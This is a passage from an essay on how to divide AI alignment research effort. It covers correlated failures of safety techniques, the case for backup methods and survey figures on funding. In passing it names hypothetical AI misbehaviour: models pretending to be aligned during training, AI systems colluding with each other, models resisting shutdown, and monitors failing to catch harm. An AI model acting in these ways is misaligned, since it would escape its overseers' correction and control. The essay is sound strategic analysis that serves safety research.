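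This does not mean that researchers should hide their results. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) reran the simulations with other numbers and found that limited communication helped only when the problem was very hard, with a small group, little evidence per round and two nearly equal methods. With six scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of poor communication shrank to about 2 percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time and the other 50%, and it had effectively disappeared when the better method reached 53%. On easier problems, sharing less only slowed everyone down. The benefit of temporary variety held up across models, but Rosenstock and colleagues argue there are always better ways to get that variety than cutting communication.

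Zollman's historical example has problems too. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living there, partly because of the stain he used. Decades later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Zollman blamed the delay on how widely Palmer's study had spread.

For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language medical literature from the decade before Palmer published and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier bacteriologists had proposed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. Meanwhile, surgeons had found that cutting a nerve to reduce stomach acid seemed to work. The hypothesis lost support because its early versions failed and a rival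 produced a useful treatment, as happens with many alignment agendas. In this case, the general idea that bacteria cause ulcers was still right.

Alignment has few research groups, and many of its experiments are small, so Zollman's effect may sometimes occur there. But MIRI's secrecy shows how much a field loses when others cannot examine a failure. It seems better to publish disappointing results promptly and pay a few people to keep working on the idea. Google DeepMind was right to publish its autoencoder results, though there was a danger that every other group would read them and stop looking inside networks before anyone had checked whether single neurons were readable.

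### Which alignment techniques would fail together?

Developers increasingly plan to use several safety techniques at once, hoping that one will work where another fails. As with a portfolio of agendas, this helps much less if the techniques tend to fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to work out which techniques have the same weaknesses. They considered seven:

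- reinforcement learning from human feedback;
- AI feedback, in which another model judges the answers by written principles;
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model;
- debate;
- representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own;
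- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

They then asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. Their discussion of the techniques gives this picture:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers refuse to accept extra cost or weaker performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, perhaps debate |
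| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, iterated amplification, perhaps Scientist AI |
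| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so adding one to the others may provide much less extra safety than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because, by this analysis, the only weakness they share is dangerous generalisation. Nobody yet knows whether developers can combine them in a leading model.

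Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual circumstances to a more reliable one that fails when everything else does. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If future models start to resist being shut down, for instance, researchers would benefit from having another training method ready.

This is a useful first attempt, but a funder cannot learn from it how large the correlations are. Two techniques in the same row might each have a 2% chance of failing under that condition, or a 90% chance. The number of shared weaknesses also depends on how one divides up the conditions. The entries are the two researchers' own judgements, which they call exploratory, and some look generous. For example, they expect representation engineering to keep working however capable models become, but the steering used in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit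 may have had unintended effects even on a current model.

Assessors could take two techniques, agree on a few realistic failures, and estimate the chance that each technique survives each failure. A better test would be for researchers to build a set of models with different hidden faults and record which faults each tool misses. Two tools that each catch 60% of the faults would be worth much more together if they miss different ones.

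### The case for a backup

Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This is an estimate of correlated failure. He sorts most current alignment research into three groups and explains how each could fail as a whole.

Some researchers study how models generalise from training, so that developers can train them in ways that produce better motives. These projects could all fail if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers design the training. Other researchers try to stop a badly motivated model from doing harm, by monitoring it or limiting what it can do. Even optimists about these methods usually expect them to fail eventually, when humans can no longer tell a true warning from a false one.

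A third group of methods tries to detect misalignment. Detection could persuade governments and companies to act, but it doesn't fix the problem. If the other two groups of methods have reached their limits, the only response left is to slow down. Christiano thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger, and expects any delay to be chaotic. People would be dealing with emergencies, and AI systems might still be poor at the conceptual work needed to invent a new method. Researchers should therefore do as much of this conceptual work as possible beforehand.

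Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and at most a 90% chance of success if they don't. A backup has at most a 10% chance of success, which is roughly ARC's estimate of its own chances, and it matters only if existing methods break down. If adding researchers affects the chances of both as it did for A and B, the best split of 100 researchers is 83 on existing methods and 17 on the backup. The backup would get 14 people if the chance of a breakdown were 20%, and 20 people if it were 30%.

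The estimate supports having a backup, but not moving most of the field to it. This agrees with Christiano's own view that most alignment researchers should study existing systems and a few should work on fundamentally new methods.

### The case for concentrating on current models

The 17 people on the backup add only about 0.8 percentage points to the overall chance of success, and that gain depends on how quickly extra staff stop being useful on existing methods. The example assumes that 20 people take existing methods to 63% of their ceiling. If reaching that level took 38 people, and the backup still needed only 20, the best division would put all 100 on existing methods. People who work on monitoring, testing and training current models can reasonably say that they are far from running out of useful work.

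They can also point out that a safety method protects nobody unless developers use it. Dung and Mai found that the techniques with the most unusual weaknesses tend to be costly or to produce less capable systems, and a company racing its competitors has strong reasons to avoid both. Modestly improving a method that every company already uses may do more good than developing a much better one that none adopts. If the greater danger is that developers will apply workable methods badly, as Christiano concedes it may be, having more people work on current models would help, but a backup method would not.

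Researchers who work on current models also find out sooner when they are wrong. They can test a monitor on this month's model and improve it before the next one arrives, while people working on a backup may wait years to learn whether it is useful.

These are good reasons for most people to work on current models, but weaker reasons for everyone to, because they all assume that today's methods will fail gradually enough for people to notice and repair them. Supporters of this work could strengthen their case by saying how many more researchers they could use well. Someone leaving a stalled agenda should probably join a monitoring team if it has ten useful projects and nobody to do them, but a neglected approach is probably the better choice if the team already has several people doing much the same experiments.

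### Where people and money are going

We have only rough figures for how effort is divided. A few hundred people are thought to do direct alignment work, and the Shallow Review estimates that pragmatic interpretability has 30 to 60 full-time staff. If the total is 300, that would be 10–20% of it.

In a February 2026 survey, people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk said where more effort should go. Of the 59 who agreed to share their answers, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The average answer on preventing AI systems themselves from taking over was −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2, very slightly in favour of less work. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected this later leaned towards less.

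The survey also let people choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. The most popular choices were public advocacy, policy, advocacy aimed at companies, and US-China relations.

The question was about extra resources, so this result does not show that leaders think technical research is unimportant. They could consider it vital but already better supplied than diplomacy. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and circulated essays promoting the cause that then came top. Some people may also have answered as if the total budget were fixed, and others as if everything could grow.

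Some organisations have made similar shifts, ARIA towards societal resilience and MIRI towards public advocacy. A researcher leaving a technical agenda may therefore find more new openings in policy or security than in another ambitious technical project. When several funders change direction together, supporting the approaches they leave becomes more valuable, provided those approaches had a real chance of working.

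People at the summit broadly agreed that a shortage of talented people limits the field more than a shortage of money does. If so, a funder that closes an agenda should worry more about where the staff go next than about where the grant goes. Paying a good researcher for three months while they look for suitable work could be worth far more to the field than it costs.

### What makes moving difficult

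Kitcher noted that the difficulty of retraining can keep scientists from moving to the fields that need them. A shorter deadline makes retraining harder to justify. Suppose a researcher needs a year to learn a new subject and produces nothing useful that year. Under the same race model as before, the new work has to be about 28% more valuable per year than the old work to make up for the lost year if dangerous systems will arrive in 4 years on average, and about 65% more valuable if they will arrive in 2.

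The time it takes to switch approaches varies greatly between people. Someone who built autoencoders already knows how to extract a model's activations and could be training probes within weeks. A mathematician from an agent foundations team might need much longer to become useful in experiments, but could probably start on the theory of debate fairly soon. A team leader can shorten the switch by looking first for work that uses the skills people already have.

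Many alignment agendas also depend on one or two people. Soares has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time. New people who can lead tend to start their own directions, and his attempts to get several of them to lead work in one direction failed. He thinks good colleagues and support might roughly double an existing leader's speed, but not much more.

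If Soares is right, freed researchers should not all join the most promising small agenda. In the example with 100 researchers, suppose B still has a ceiling of 0.2 but needs only a tenth as many people to get equally close to it. The best division then assigns B about 10 people instead of 32. An agenda this small costs little to fund, but it may end when its leader takes another job. A funder that wants to preserve one could pay for a second researcher who understands it well enough to continue alone.

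Leading AI companies attract many of the people who could do this work. One summit attendee thought that most AI safety fellowships are in practice internship programmes for these companies. Working there has advantages, since staff can study the strongest models and may see their methods put to use. Dung and Mai think the companies are well placed to test whether debate works alongside ordinary training.

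Agendas that seem technically independent can fail together if they have the same employer. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its computing power and its leaders for reasons that had little to do with its research, and any other safety project under the same management faced the same risk. Companies also have little reason to develop methods that would make their products slower or less capable. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects should develop such methods, particularly Scientist AI. An independent funder that can pay only a few salaries will probably add most by funding promising work that no company has a commercial reason to do.
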